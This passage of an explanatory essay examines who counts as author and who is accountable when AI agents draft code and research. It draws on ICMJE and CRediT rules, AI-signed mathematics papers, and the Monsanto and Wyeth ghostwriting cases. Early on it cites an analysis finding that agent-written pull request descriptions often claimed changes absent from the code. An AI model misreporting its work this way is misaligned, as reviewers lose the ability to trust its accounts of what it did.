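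There is good reason for the distinction. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 agent-written pull requests. When the description didn't match the code, the most common problem was that the description claimed a change that wasn't in the code. An agent that misreports its changes could also misreport its reasons for making them.

### Asking people afterwards

If the log is unclear, an investigator could ask Ben and Carla. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to ask soon. In the study, 184 people thought of solutions to everyday problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each solution. They worked on some ideas and sentences alone and on others with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw their sentences again and said whether the idea behind each had come from them alone or with AI support.

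People correctly identified the source of an idea about 92 per cent of the time when they had done everything themselves. This fell to 79 per cent when they had used AI for both the idea and the sentence, and to 64 per cent when the idea was their own but the AI had helped with the sentence. Accuracy was lowest, at 38 per cent, when the idea came from the AI and the person put it into words. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, so people were systematically mistaking the AI's ideas for their own in these cases.

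When people had used AI for only one of the two steps, they were no more confident about the source of an idea when they were right than when they were wrong.

The dose case most resembles the third arrangement, in which a person supplies an idea and the AI develops it. A week after the review, Ben might honestly remember wanting a threshold of 150 mg, or deny wanting a higher threshold at all. The comparison is loose, since the participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and a reviewer might better remember an argument about a dangerous drug. Ben could also reread his comment, although he couldn't learn from it what he had been thinking when he wrote it.

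### Tracing the small decisions

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, tried to recover this kind of influence from the conversation itself. Their tool, CoTrace, uses a language model to break a conversation into small actions, such as a request or a proposal, and to list the specific requirements that the result came to have. The model then judges whether each action created a requirement directly, prompted it indirectly or had nothing to do with it. A participant's share in shaping a requirement comes from adding up these influences:

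M(p, r) = Σ I(a → r)

M(p, r) is participant p's score for requirement r, and I(a → r) is the influence of action a on that requirement. The sum includes actions in which p proposed or shaped something, but not those in which p only carried it out.

In the dose case, one requirement is that the warning appears only above 150 mg. The agent created this requirement directly, and Ben's complaint prompted it. If direct influence counts as 1 and indirect influence as 0.5, the agent scores 1 and Ben 0.5, so Ben has a third of the influence. If indirect influence counts as only 0.2, his share falls to a sixth. Both weights for indirect influence are invented for this example, but any such score needs one, and the conversation doesn't determine which is right. Kim and colleagues describe their scores as estimates, not as measures of responsibility.

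In 638 real chatbot conversations analysed with CoTrace, people mostly set the goals. The AI accounted for only 11 to 26 per cent of the shaping of goals overall, but for a much larger share of the detail. In data analysis, for example, it introduced 47 per cent of the specific requirements.

Agents that could act without first sending a message introduced fewer requirements than chatbots did, only about 6 per cent in data analysis. This seems to be evidence against the idea that agents quietly make the small decisions. However, those agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. CoTrace also works from what the participants say to each other, so it may miss a number that an agent picks silently.

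In simulations where one language model played the user and another the assistant, the assistant normally introduced 31 per cent of the requirements, but 70 per cent when the researchers encouraged the simulated user to be vague. The comment "This warning fires too often" is vague and may not even be a request, so the agent probably supplied most of the details.

Kim and colleagues also showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations about planning a trip. Participants' average rating of how much of the work they had carried out themselves then fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Nine said they noticed something they had missed before. One agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions." The sample is tiny, and the tool's scores may have influenced the new ratings, as the researchers acknowledge.

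In another test, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and examined the same records of how students had used AI for an assignment. They broadly agreed on what had happened, but for one student's work, one evaluator gave a 0 and the other kept the original grade of 100. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes the general point that records of contributions can be evidence for a decision about accountability but cannot settle it.

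### Evidence that never existed

Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) criticise what they call the "documentation trap" in *Nobody Did This*, their plan for a workshop on work that people do together through AI agents. The trap is the assumption that evidence of who contributed what exists somewhere and only needs to be found. If someone develops an idea in conversation with an agent, there may never have been a clear boundary between their contribution and the agent's for a log to record.

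Imteyaz and colleagues contrast a record of how something came about with what they call "witnessed contribution". A contribution is witnessed when other people could recognise it as someone's judgment, respond to it and hold that person answerable. A log can show that someone prompted an agent, reviewed the result and accepted it, but in their view it cannot show whether an idea was that person's own or whether the person could defend it.

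In one exercise in the workshop plan, participants receive a report, its earlier drafts and a log of everything the agents did. They must work out who had the main idea, whose view won when two people disagreed, which contributions survived the agent's rewriting and who should be accountable if the report's main claim is wrong. The organisers predict that participants will find no definitive answers. But the organisers also construct the materials, so the exercise can illustrate their argument without doing much to test it.

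Manji's audit is a better test, and it supports only part of the argument. Much of the evidence did exist, although GitHub didn't display it. Manji found from the session logs that agents had submitted all 86 approvals and opened 330 of the 342 unlabelled pull requests from his account that he could check. On 14 October, GitHub credited him with seven merges in 58 seconds. The log showed that an agent session had made them with a single command, and the session's notes contained its plan. An investigator with only GitHub's record would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who acted.

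Some evidence had been recorded but was unavailable, such as the deleted logs and those on the engineers' computers. Longer retention would solve much of this storage and access problem.

The missing decisions are a harder problem. When Manji himself decided to accept a change, he could easily have recorded it in a one-line note that the agent had no way to write, but nobody kept such a record. When he left the decision to a session, a record could show that he had delegated it, but no log could contain his judgment of that change, because he never made one. The workshop's argument is right about the delegated changes, and Manji can't say how many of the 86 were delegated.

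It may be right about Ben too. He might have found the warnings annoying without ever considering whether the threshold should go up. In that case, he had no preferred threshold for even a perfect log to record. If someone asked him after the missed warning what threshold he had wanted, he might well give an answer, but it could be an opinion he formed only when asked.

Still, a review comment has an advantage over a private conversation with a chatbot, because colleagues can see it. Carla could have asked Ben which warnings he meant, and he would have had to form a view and defend it. His contribution would then have been witnessed in the workshop's sense. The agent's speed makes such questions less likely. When a new version appears a few minutes after the complaint, people tend to discuss that version and have little reason to go back and ask what the complaint meant.

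## Would the person who comments count as an author?

If the dose warning were a scientific paper, someone would have to decide whose names to put on it. Medical journals have detailed rules for this because authorship affects careers and readers need to know whom to ask when a paper looks wrong. The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors whose recommendations thousands of journals say they follow.

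### The four criteria

Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

- Contribution: she contributed substantially to the work's conception or design, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
- Writing: she drafted the work or took part in "reviewing it critically for important intellectual content".
- Approval: she gave final approval to the version that the journal publishes.
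- Accountability: she agreed to answer for every aspect of the work, so that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

(ICMJE numbers the criteria and does not name them.)

The ICMJE criteria are meant to reserve authorship for people who deserve credit and can take responsibility. The contribution criterion excludes people who only raised funds or generally supervised the research group. The writing criterion excludes people who, for example, collected blood samples but had no part in working out what the paper would claim. The approval criterion protects people from finding their names on a version they have never seen. ICMJE added the accountability criterion in 2013, after some authors responded to questions about misconduct in their papers by saying they hadn't worked on that part. Authors don't have to do all the work themselves, but they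 should know which co-author is responsible for each part.

A person can therefore be an author without writing any of the paper. Suppose a professor helps to design a drug trial and her student writes it up. She comments that the trial had too few patients to support the student's conclusion, the student rewrites it, and she approves the new version and agrees to answer for it. Her comment meets the writing criterion. If she had only commented, she would belong in the acknowledgments, with her written permission. ICMJE suggests wording such as "critically reviewed the study proposal" there.

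An unusually good comment might also meet the contribution criterion, for example by proposing the analysis that the paper reports. But a comment alone cannot make someone an author, because an author must also later approve the finished version and agree to answer for it.

ICMJE also says that anyone who meets the contribution criterion should get the chance to take part in reviewing, drafting and approving the paper. Otherwise, a research team could deny a colleague authorship by never showing her the draft and then pointing out that she had neither reviewed nor approved it. This protection does not cover people who have only commented on the paper.

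### Why peer reviewers are not authors

Journals send manuscripts to outside experts, called peer reviewers, who advise on whether to publish and what to change. Their comments can reshape a paper more than a co-author's do. A reviewer might ask for another experiment, and its result might become the main finding. The writing criterion, read literally, covers her, and the contribution criterion may too. Yet nobody lists her as an author, and the authors often don't know who she is.

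This is partly because the reviewer agreed to advise an editor on whether the work is good enough, and she could hardly do that impartially if she were going to be named as an author. She also reads the manuscript in confidence, since ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* treats submitted manuscripts as the authors' privileged communication.

The other reason a reviewer isn't counted as an author is that her comments go to the authors, who can refuse them. The authors normally reply to each comment, saying what they changed or why they changed nothing. If they run the extra experiment she suggested, they decide how to do it, check the result and put their names to it, so they have adopted her idea as their own by the time it appears in print.

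Ben resembles a peer reviewer, since he criticised work he had not made and did not approve the result. But his comment went to the agent, where a peer reviewer's would go to the authors, and the agent raised the threshold without anyone who would answer for the program first deciding that he was right. Carla came closest to deciding that, but she may only have checked that the new code ran. A peer reviewer can leave accountability to the authors, who answer for the paper. Ben may have assumed that someone would also answer for the dose warning.

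### What CRediT records

Many journals also publish a statement of what each person did, a practice called contributorship. These statements usually draw on the 14 roles in CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which include conceptualization, software, validation and funding acquisition. A person can have more than one role and can share a role with others.

Two CRediT roles could describe people who steer an agent. "Supervision" means oversight and leadership of the research, including mentoring. It might suit Schwartz, the physicist who directed Claude Code, although CRediT's designers presumably had human students in mind. "Writing – review and editing" includes critical review, commentary and revision by members of the original research group. The journal's peer reviewer would not qualify, but Ben would if he belongs to Ana's team. CRediT can therefore record a commenter whom ICMJE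 would not accept as an author.

A CRediT statement for the dose warning might list Ana under conceptualization, Ben under review and editing, and Carla under validation. Even if every entry were true, a pharmacy that wanted to know why the warning failed would not know whom to call, because CRediT records people's roles but not who must explain a decision or correct it.

The CRediT taxonomy of contributor roles gives the same label to a five-word complaint and to fifty pages of detailed criticism, although journals can add whether each person's role was leading, equal or supporting. ICMJE strongly encourages journals to publish what each person contributed, but notes that this leaves open how much someone must contribute, and how well, to qualify as an author. It developed its authorship criteria to settle that question.

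### Ana, Ben, Carla and the agent

If the code were a paper, the criteria would apply roughly as follows.

| | Contribution | Writing | Approval | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes, she asked for the warning | No sign that she reviewed the code | No | No recorded agreement |
| Ben | Doubtful | Arguably | No | No recorded agreement |
| Carla | No | Only if she examined the threshold | Yes | No recorded agreement |
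| The agent | Yes | Yes | No | Not possible, according to ICMJE |

Ana's claim depends on whether asking for a warning is a "substantial" contribution to its design. It probably is if she also specified the drug, the dose and the circumstances, but this is less clear if she wrote one line and left the rest to the agent.

Ben's strongest claim to authorship is under the writing criterion. His comment is short, but it concerns when the warning should appear, which is central to the warning's purpose. A comment about a misspelt label would not qualify. His contribution to the design is more doubtful because he didn't suggest 150 mg or any other change to the threshold.

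Carla approved the final version, but she was checking someone else's work, whereas ICMJE means the approval an author gives to a paper she presents as her own. The agent designed and wrote nearly everything, so it has the strongest claim to meeting the criteria for contribution and writing, but no claim to meeting those for final approval and accountability.

Nobody meets all four criteria, and the same thing could easily happen on a real project. When a programmer writes code and opens a pull request, she approves it as an author does, by offering it as her work, and her colleague's approval is an extra check. When an agent opens the pull request, the colleague's approval may be the only one from a human. A rule like GitHub's also prevents Ana, who is best placed to adopt the work, from giving the approval that counts. The rule exists for a good reason, and Ana can still read the code and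 state that she will answer for it, but the rule doesn't require her to.

Ana could have met the remaining requirements for authorship at any time before the merge, because a person can review, approve and accept accountability for work after an agent has finished it. Schwartz did all three for his paper. But nobody can contribute the idea for work that already exists. If the agent had proposed the warning unprompted, it is unclear whether even thorough checking would have made Ana its author. ICMJE makes humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI, but it does not specify which humans when none of them qualifies as an author.

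### Why ICMJE bars AI authors

ICMJE has barred listing AI as an author since 2023. In its guidance on authorship, the committee explains that chatbots "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work." In an update announced in January, ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI, where it repeats that authors should neither list an AI as an author nor cite it as one. Under this section, people are ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI, and for crediting sources that a model may have used without attribution. They should also disclose which tool they used and why.

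Journals publish papers by people who died before the final version was ready, though a dead author can neither approve it nor answer a letter about it. This precedent makes it awkward to reject an AI as an author because it can't be accountable. The natural reply, that the living co-authors answer for the paper, is a good one, but it supports a weaker rule than ICMJE's. That rule would require every paper to have at least one accountable author, and would let an AI share the byline with her.

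Other critics focus on credit. In *AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023), the philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Patrick Lin ask how much of the AI's contribution survives in the finished work, and whether a human would normally receive credit for something similar. If most of it survives and a human would receive credit, leaving the AI off the byline could make readers think the human authors had the idea. ICMJE's remedy is disclosure, which can be more informative than a byline because it can describe what the AI did. But the examples in ICMJE's guidance are writing assistance, data collection, analysis and figures, and don't include an AI that supplied the paper's main idea.

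An agent can also do much of what accountability involves. It can explain a proof, answer questions at any hour and correct mistakes, probably faster than most professors. This is a serious objection to the claim that an AI can't be responsible, but Bovens's definition of accountability also includes possible consequences. An editor can refuse to deal with an author who gives bad answers, and the author's career may suffer. The model that wrote a paper has no career, and its developer may have replaced it by the time someone finds an error. A model's agreement to be accountable would also mean little, since anyone could get it by asking.

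In *Authorship and ChatGPT* (2024), René van Woudenberg, Chris Ranalli and Daniel Bracker go further and argue that ChatGPT cannot be an author because it cannot assert or promise anything, has no beliefs or intentions, and cannot take responsibility for its text. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs, and the answer might change as the systems do. An editor can leave that question open because she needs someone who will still be there in five years and has something to lose.

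An AI company might meet that need. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that it later corrected the announcement to recognise the contribution of Spanish researchers. The following month it withdrew three of its 722 AI-written mathematics papers within a day because of a sign error, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Both times the company, not the model, put things right. But OpenAI had chosen to publish that work under its own name, whereas the company that sold Ana her agent had probably never seen the dose warning.

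### A conference that required AI authors

In October 2025, James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held Agents4Science, an online conference that reversed ICMJE's rule by requiring each paper to list an AI system as its first author. The organisers also required a checklist of how much of the work AI had done at each stage, from developing the hypothesis to writing the text. AI systems reviewed the submissions, and the organisers accepted 48 papers.

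People could still be co-authors, as the organisers describe in *Exploring the Use of AI Authors and Reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). The conference is therefore a better test of credit than of accountability, because it gave AI systems the most prominent place on the byline while a reader with a complaint could still write to a person.

### The paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper signed "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns bounded linear operators, rules for moving the points in a type of infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space. The question was whether every such rule keeps the points of some smaller part of the space within that part, and the paper constructs one that doesn't. According to a note at the end of the paper, as reported in Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia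 artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the text.

Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the AI is the only listed author. ICMJE would not allow this, but it is unclear whose name could replace Claude's if Anthropic removed it. The researchers reviewed the work critically and presumably approved it, but the note does not credit them with any part in conceiving the proof.

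The lack of a human author matters less here than it would in medicine, because a computer has checked the proof and nobody needs to vouch for its logic. Anthropic published a version in Lean, a language in which the computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three checking programs.

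But accountability in ICMJE's sense covers every aspect of a work. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper, and it lists differences between the two versions, including a factor of two in one estimate (Matemáticas y sus fronteras). People have to judge whether such differences matter. Go Check Yourself did part of this work by confirming that the Lean theorem is about Hilbert spaces, not a broader class of spaces for which mathematicians already knew the answer.

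Lean can't check attribution either. The paper acknowledges that Claude, while working on the proof, read a construction from an October result by OpenAI. If OpenAI's researchers thought the acknowledgment was inadequate, they could complain to Anthropic, but the byline doesn't name a person who has agreed to handle such a complaint.

An earlier attempt on the same problem shows what a named author can do. In January 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer. Within days, the argument turned out to have a gap. When they couldn't close it, they withdrew the paper and promised not to announce anything new until other specialists had reviewed the work. In 2016 they published what they could save, without claiming to have solved the problem (Matemáticas y sus fronteras). Anthropic could also withdraw a faulty paper, but Gallardo and Cowen had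 their own reputations at stake, and they committed to handling future announcements differently.

A person can also understand a proof without being accountable for it. Within days of Claude's paper, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of its construction, according to Go Check Yourself. He can probably answer most questions about the argument, but he never agreed to be accountable for the paper.

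Credit for Anthropic's results has varied. Less than two weeks earlier, Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a mathematician at the company, helped by Claude, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Novaknown describes that proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean that no human has read. Yet a proof that several people had read and confirmed carried only an AI's name. A press report is not a byline, but neither reliably shows who understood the work.

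### When people sign for an AI's idea

On 23 November 2026, three computer scientists made the opposite choice from Anthropic's. Their paper, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026), solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. An earlier method could already find one in time proportional to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices, which the new method avoids.

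Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three authors' account of how they produced their work. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the OpenAI model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the work, and simplified and clarified it.

Under ICMJE's rules, which were not written for mathematics, whether the three people who checked the proof count as authors would depend on the contribution criterion. They reviewed the work critically, and by publishing it under their names they approved it and at least implicitly accepted accountability. If verifying and simplifying a proof counts as analysis, they qualify as authors, though they say the main ideas are not theirs. If it doesn't, the paper has no authors, even though they have checked it and are prepared to answer questions about it.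 That conclusion is hard to accept, and it makes the contribution criterion look like the weak point in ICMJE's rules, because it works only if the people who can answer for a work also had a substantial part in creating it.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 responses from mathematicians, describes the norm in mathematics as being that authors should understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The norm doesn't mention having had the idea, perhaps because until recently nobody needed to mention it. Khanna and his co-authors appear to satisfy this norm. One of the principles in *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) is that authorship and scientific recognition "must be rethought".

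Most cases are probably less clear-cut. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), another paper on spanning trees, states that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, and that they verified the correctness and originality of everything in the paper. They may well have contributed to its conception, but a reader can't tell how much. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, raises the same difficulty for someone who chooses a problem, writes the prompts, guides the exploration and selects the final argument. That person may have sent hundreds of prompts, and each could be anything from a decisive idea to "try again".

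Two online archives treat authorship differently. GenRxiv, which is for research that AI largely produced, accepts only human authors, identified by their ORCID researcher numbers. They must have reviewed the work and checked its accuracy, but they don't have to disclose what the AI did, so readers can know who vouches for a paper without knowing how it was produced. Hexagon, an archive for mathematics and theoretical computer science, lists the person who contributed each work. Separate labels indicate whether people wrote most of the text and how much of the work a human understands.

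A Hexagon-style label for the dose warning would have been awkward to fill in, because nobody is known to have checked the 150 mg threshold and put their name to it. Khanna and his co-authors did both for an idea they hadn't come up with. Ben could have done the same by looking up the dose and telling the others that he would answer for the number. His complaint alone would not make him an author under ICMJE's criteria or the mathematicians' norm.

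## What do ghost-authorship scandals teach?

A byline can mislead readers by leaving out someone who did enough work to count as an author, called a ghost author, or by naming someone who didn't, called a guest author. The two often occur together, because a company's staff can write a paper and then find professors to sign it. Two cases, one about a weedkiller and the other about a hormone treatment for menopause, are unusually well documented because lawsuits made the companies' internal emails public.

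### The glyphosate review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long safety review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The byline listed Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, Robert Kroes, a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht, and Ian Munro, a toxicologist at the Canadian consultancy Cantox. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under present and expected conditions of use. The acknowledgments thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and listed several who had given "scientific support", but no Monsanto employee was on the byline. By late 2025 other papers had cited the review 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*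 (2025).

The manuscript was nearly finished in June 1999, when Douglas Bryant of Cantox sent Monsanto a progress report. Williams had completed his final edits and was pleased with the document, Bryant wrote, but Bryant was still waiting for comments from Kroes (Heydens, 1999). Monsanto's staff were checking the text for errors. William Heydens, a Monsanto toxicologist, replied that the plan should also include his own review of the final manuscript, with the reviewers' comments marked, before it went to the publisher (Heydens, 1999). The "reviewers" were apparently the outside scientists. If so, two of the later listed authors were acting as commenters, and Heydens, who was not listed, was acting as an approver.

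About six weeks later, Heydens sent Munro the text, tables and references, and joked that he had sprouted gray hairs "during the writing of this thing". He added that everyone at Monsanto had agreed to make Munro an author. *Praise & Polo Shirts*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, dates this email to 30 July. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* reports that, after publication, a Monsanto official praised seven colleagues for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building". She planned to use the review to defend Roundup around the world. In another email, someone asked whether the team could have Roundup polo shirts.

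In the best-known email, from 2015, Heydens suggested "keeping the cost down by us doing the writing" for a new paper, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded his colleagues that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

Heydens later denied this under oath, in testimony published by Wisner Baum (2017), a law firm on the side of people suing Monsanto. He said he had been brainstorming in 2015 and had misremembered the earlier paper, and that it was "absolutely false" that he had ghostwritten it. In a second excerpt from Wisner Baum (2017), he said the gray hairs probably referred to a lengthy process and that Munro was always going to be an author.

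The emails from 1999 and 2000 also mention writing by Monsanto's staff, so the 2015 email was probably not just a slip of memory. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, two researchers who studied the paper's influence, conclude in Undark (2025) that Monsanto employees largely conceived and drafted the paper. But the emails do not show how much of the text the staff wrote, or how much the three authors changed.

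The documents became public in 2017. That year, Williams's college told *Science* magazine it had found no evidence that he had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers, and scientists kept citing the review. Kaurov and Oreskes asked for a retraction in July 2025, and the journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, said theirs was the first complaint he had received. Kaurov guessed that it took so long because "everyone thought that someone else would do it," as quoted in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*.

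Van den Berg retracted the paper in late November 2025. He wrote that Monsanto employees may have helped write it without being credited as co-authors, and that the company may have made undisclosed payments to the authors. According to the notice, as Nestle (2026) quotes it, it was unclear which parts Monsanto's employees had written, and this cast doubt on the integrity of the conclusions. He also objected that the conclusions about cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when others existed. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not respond to van den Berg.

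### The case for reversing the retraction

In July 2026, 66 scientists asked the journal to restore the paper. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call the retraction censorship, because the notice identifies no fraud and, in their view, no real scientific flaw.

They have a good answer to the complaint about missing studies. Those studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not share them, and the paper said so. Later reviewers who had access to them reached similar conclusions. But some of these later reviews are less independent than the editorial implies. One had a Monsanto employee as a co-author, and its lead author, Helmut Greim, also signed the editorial. Another summarised the work of four "independent expert panels", which Monsanto funded, according to Heydens's testimony.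 The assessments by regulators in Europe and the United States are better evidence that the conclusions were right, though the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer, which is a separate question from who wrote the paper.

Borgert and colleagues also argue that the paper was open about Monsanto's role. They cite the European Food Safety Authority, which said its experts were "under no illusion" about the authors' links to the company. But in the passage that AgFunderNews quotes, the authority's reason was that the paper acknowledged receiving unpublished studies from Monsanto. A reader could learn from the acknowledgments that Monsanto supplied studies without suspecting that it might also have written some of the text. In Undark's interview *Christopher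 Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), Borgert conceded that if the 2015 email was accurate, Monsanto's staff "probably should have been authors", but he still would not call it ghostwriting because the paper acknowledged them.

The criticism of the journal's investigation is fairer. Van den Berg apparently never contacted Bryant or the Monsanto scientists whom the paper thanked, and they could have explained how the drafting worked. Williams's silence 25 years after publication doesn't prove anything.

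Ten of the 66 disclosed recent work connected with glyphosate, and Borgert told Undark he hoped that Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, or someone else would pay the publication fee of more than $6,400. That is a reason to check their arguments, but not to dismiss them. Their arguments show that nobody has proved the review's conclusions wrong. But a review article gives its authors' judgment of many studies, and this one covered unpublished studies that readers could not check. If readers can't tell whether the judgment was the authors' or Monsanto's, the article has lost much of its value even if every sentence is true. The journal could have corrected the byline instead, but someone would have had to confirm who had written what.

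Van den Berg has refused to reverse the decision, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). As of June 2026, another publisher was investigating Greim's review and a 2013 paper by two other toxicologists. Authors on both papers stand by them, and one said his paper "was not ghostwritten".

### Wyeth's hormone papers

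Wyeth sold Prempro, a hormone treatment for menopause. In 2002 a large trial found that such treatment raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease. More than 14,000 people later sued. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used about 1,500 documents from the lawsuits, in which she had been a paid expert witness, to reconstruct how Wyeth produced papers with a company called DesignWrite. The usual order was as follows:

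1. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings on what to publish. DesignWrite helped to choose the data, the journals and the authors.
2. A DesignWrite writer produced the first draft.
3. Wyeth commented, and DesignWrite worked the comments into a second draft.
4. DesignWrite sent this company-approved draft to the doctor whose name would appear on it, and worked any comments from the doctor into a third draft.
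5. DesignWrite helped to submit the paper, and its writers answered the journal's editors and peer reviewers.

DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials and, at first, $20,000 for a review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the doctors received money for signing. By its own count, DesignWrite's work led to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products between 1997 and 2003.

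A paper could have a conclusion before it had an author. In June 2000, people at a planning meeting suggested a doctor named John Eden as the author of a paper that would question whether progestins, one of the two kinds of hormone in Prempro, caused breast cancer. The ghostwriter was assigned to explain, among other things, why progestins might not be responsible. Eden's paper appeared in 2003, the year after the large trial, and described the evidence from population studies as inconsistent.

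Some doctors did insist on changes. DesignWrite invited Sandra Leiblum to co-author a paper on menopause and sexuality. DesignWrite's Karen Mittleman promised her complete editorial control and told her, "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" Leiblum asked whether she would be "more of an 'editor'" than a writer. She found many factual errors and too much emphasis on hormones, and agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite made her changes. Another author tried to add the ghostwriter to the byline but failed.

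Fugh-Berman concludes that authors could generally revise a paper as long as they kept its marketing message. One author asked to shorten a paper on bone loss and aim it at practising doctors. The planners agreed, provided that the paper still presented hormones as the most cost-effective way to prevent bone loss. Wyeth also considered reusing earlier papers under new authors' names. A Wyeth employee explained that the new authors should start from Mittleman's draft, which Wyeth owned, not the version the first author had modified.

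Wyeth sometimes disclosed its funding. In 2001 it paid for a medical journal's supplement on hormones and breast health, which went to 128,000 physicians. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from the company and stated that the opinions were the authors' own. It did not mention DesignWrite, which had prepared the articles from the speakers' slides. Wyeth's marketing staff had also commented on drafts.

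### How common are ghosts and guests?

The highest estimates come from comparing research plans with published papers. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (2007), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 44 trials that companies had initiated and Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 33 of the trials, or 75 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 87 per cent), they found ghost authors, people who had written the research plan, analysed the data or written the paper but appeared neither on the byline nor in the acknowledgments. When they also counted people whom a paper thanked but should have listed as authors, the figure rose to 40 trials, or 91 per cent.

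The ghost authors in 31 trials were statisticians, so the 75 per cent figure is not the share of papers that hired writers produced. Gøtzsche and colleagues believe they missed some ghost authors because they had little information about anyone other than the statisticians.

The two definitions also differ on whether the Monsanto scientists thanked by name in the glyphosate review were ghost authors. They could be under the wider definition, but not under the narrower one, however much they wrote. In his testimony, Heydens preferred something close to the narrower definition, describing a ghost author as someone who makes a significant intellectual contribution "without being recognized".

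Surveys, in which authors report on their own papers, give lower figures. *Transgression in scientific communication* summarises a survey of medical journal articles from 1996, in which 19 per cent had guest authors and 11 per cent had ghosts. Wislar and colleagues (2011), in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, repeated the survey for articles that six leading journals published in 2008. Based on 630 replies, about 18 per cent had guest authors and 8 per cent had ghosts. Authors may not want to admit to either, so the true rates could be higher.

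*And the credit goes to …* (2022) applied ICMJE's authorship criteria to about 1,880 papers by social scientists. Roughly 3 per cent had a ghost author and 43 per cent had at least one guest author. But the rate of guest authorship depends on the definition. In *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, a survey of orthopaedic researchers, it was 41.9 per cent by the formal criteria and 14.7 per cent by the researchers' own judgment.

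No reliable current figure exists for ghostwriting by companies like DesignWrite. *A portrait of commissioned literature* (2026) attributes this to the industry's secrecy and describes the older estimates as dated and hard to compare. One of these is that such companies managed between 18 and 40 per cent of the articles about the antidepressant Zoloft.

### When an agent drafts and a person signs

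If an AI agent replaces DesignWrite's writer, the second half of Wyeth's process resembles ordinary work with an agent, in which the agent drafts, a person comments, the agent revises and the person signs. Mittleman's offer to Leiblum, with its tireless postdocs and complete editorial control, could almost describe an agent.

Working this way doesn't make someone a guest author. Schwartz, for example, checked his agent's physics and took full responsibility for the paper. Borgert and colleagues disclose that they used AI to assemble their own summaries of the issues into a rough first draft.

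A person who mostly accepts the agent's draft is closer to Wyeth's doctors. The doctors' signatures implied control that they often didn't have, partly because it is hard to gain control by commenting on a finished draft. A reviewer can notice a wrong sentence fairly easily but is much less likely to notice that a study has been left out. Someone reviewing an agent's draft has the same difficulty, even though nobody planned it.

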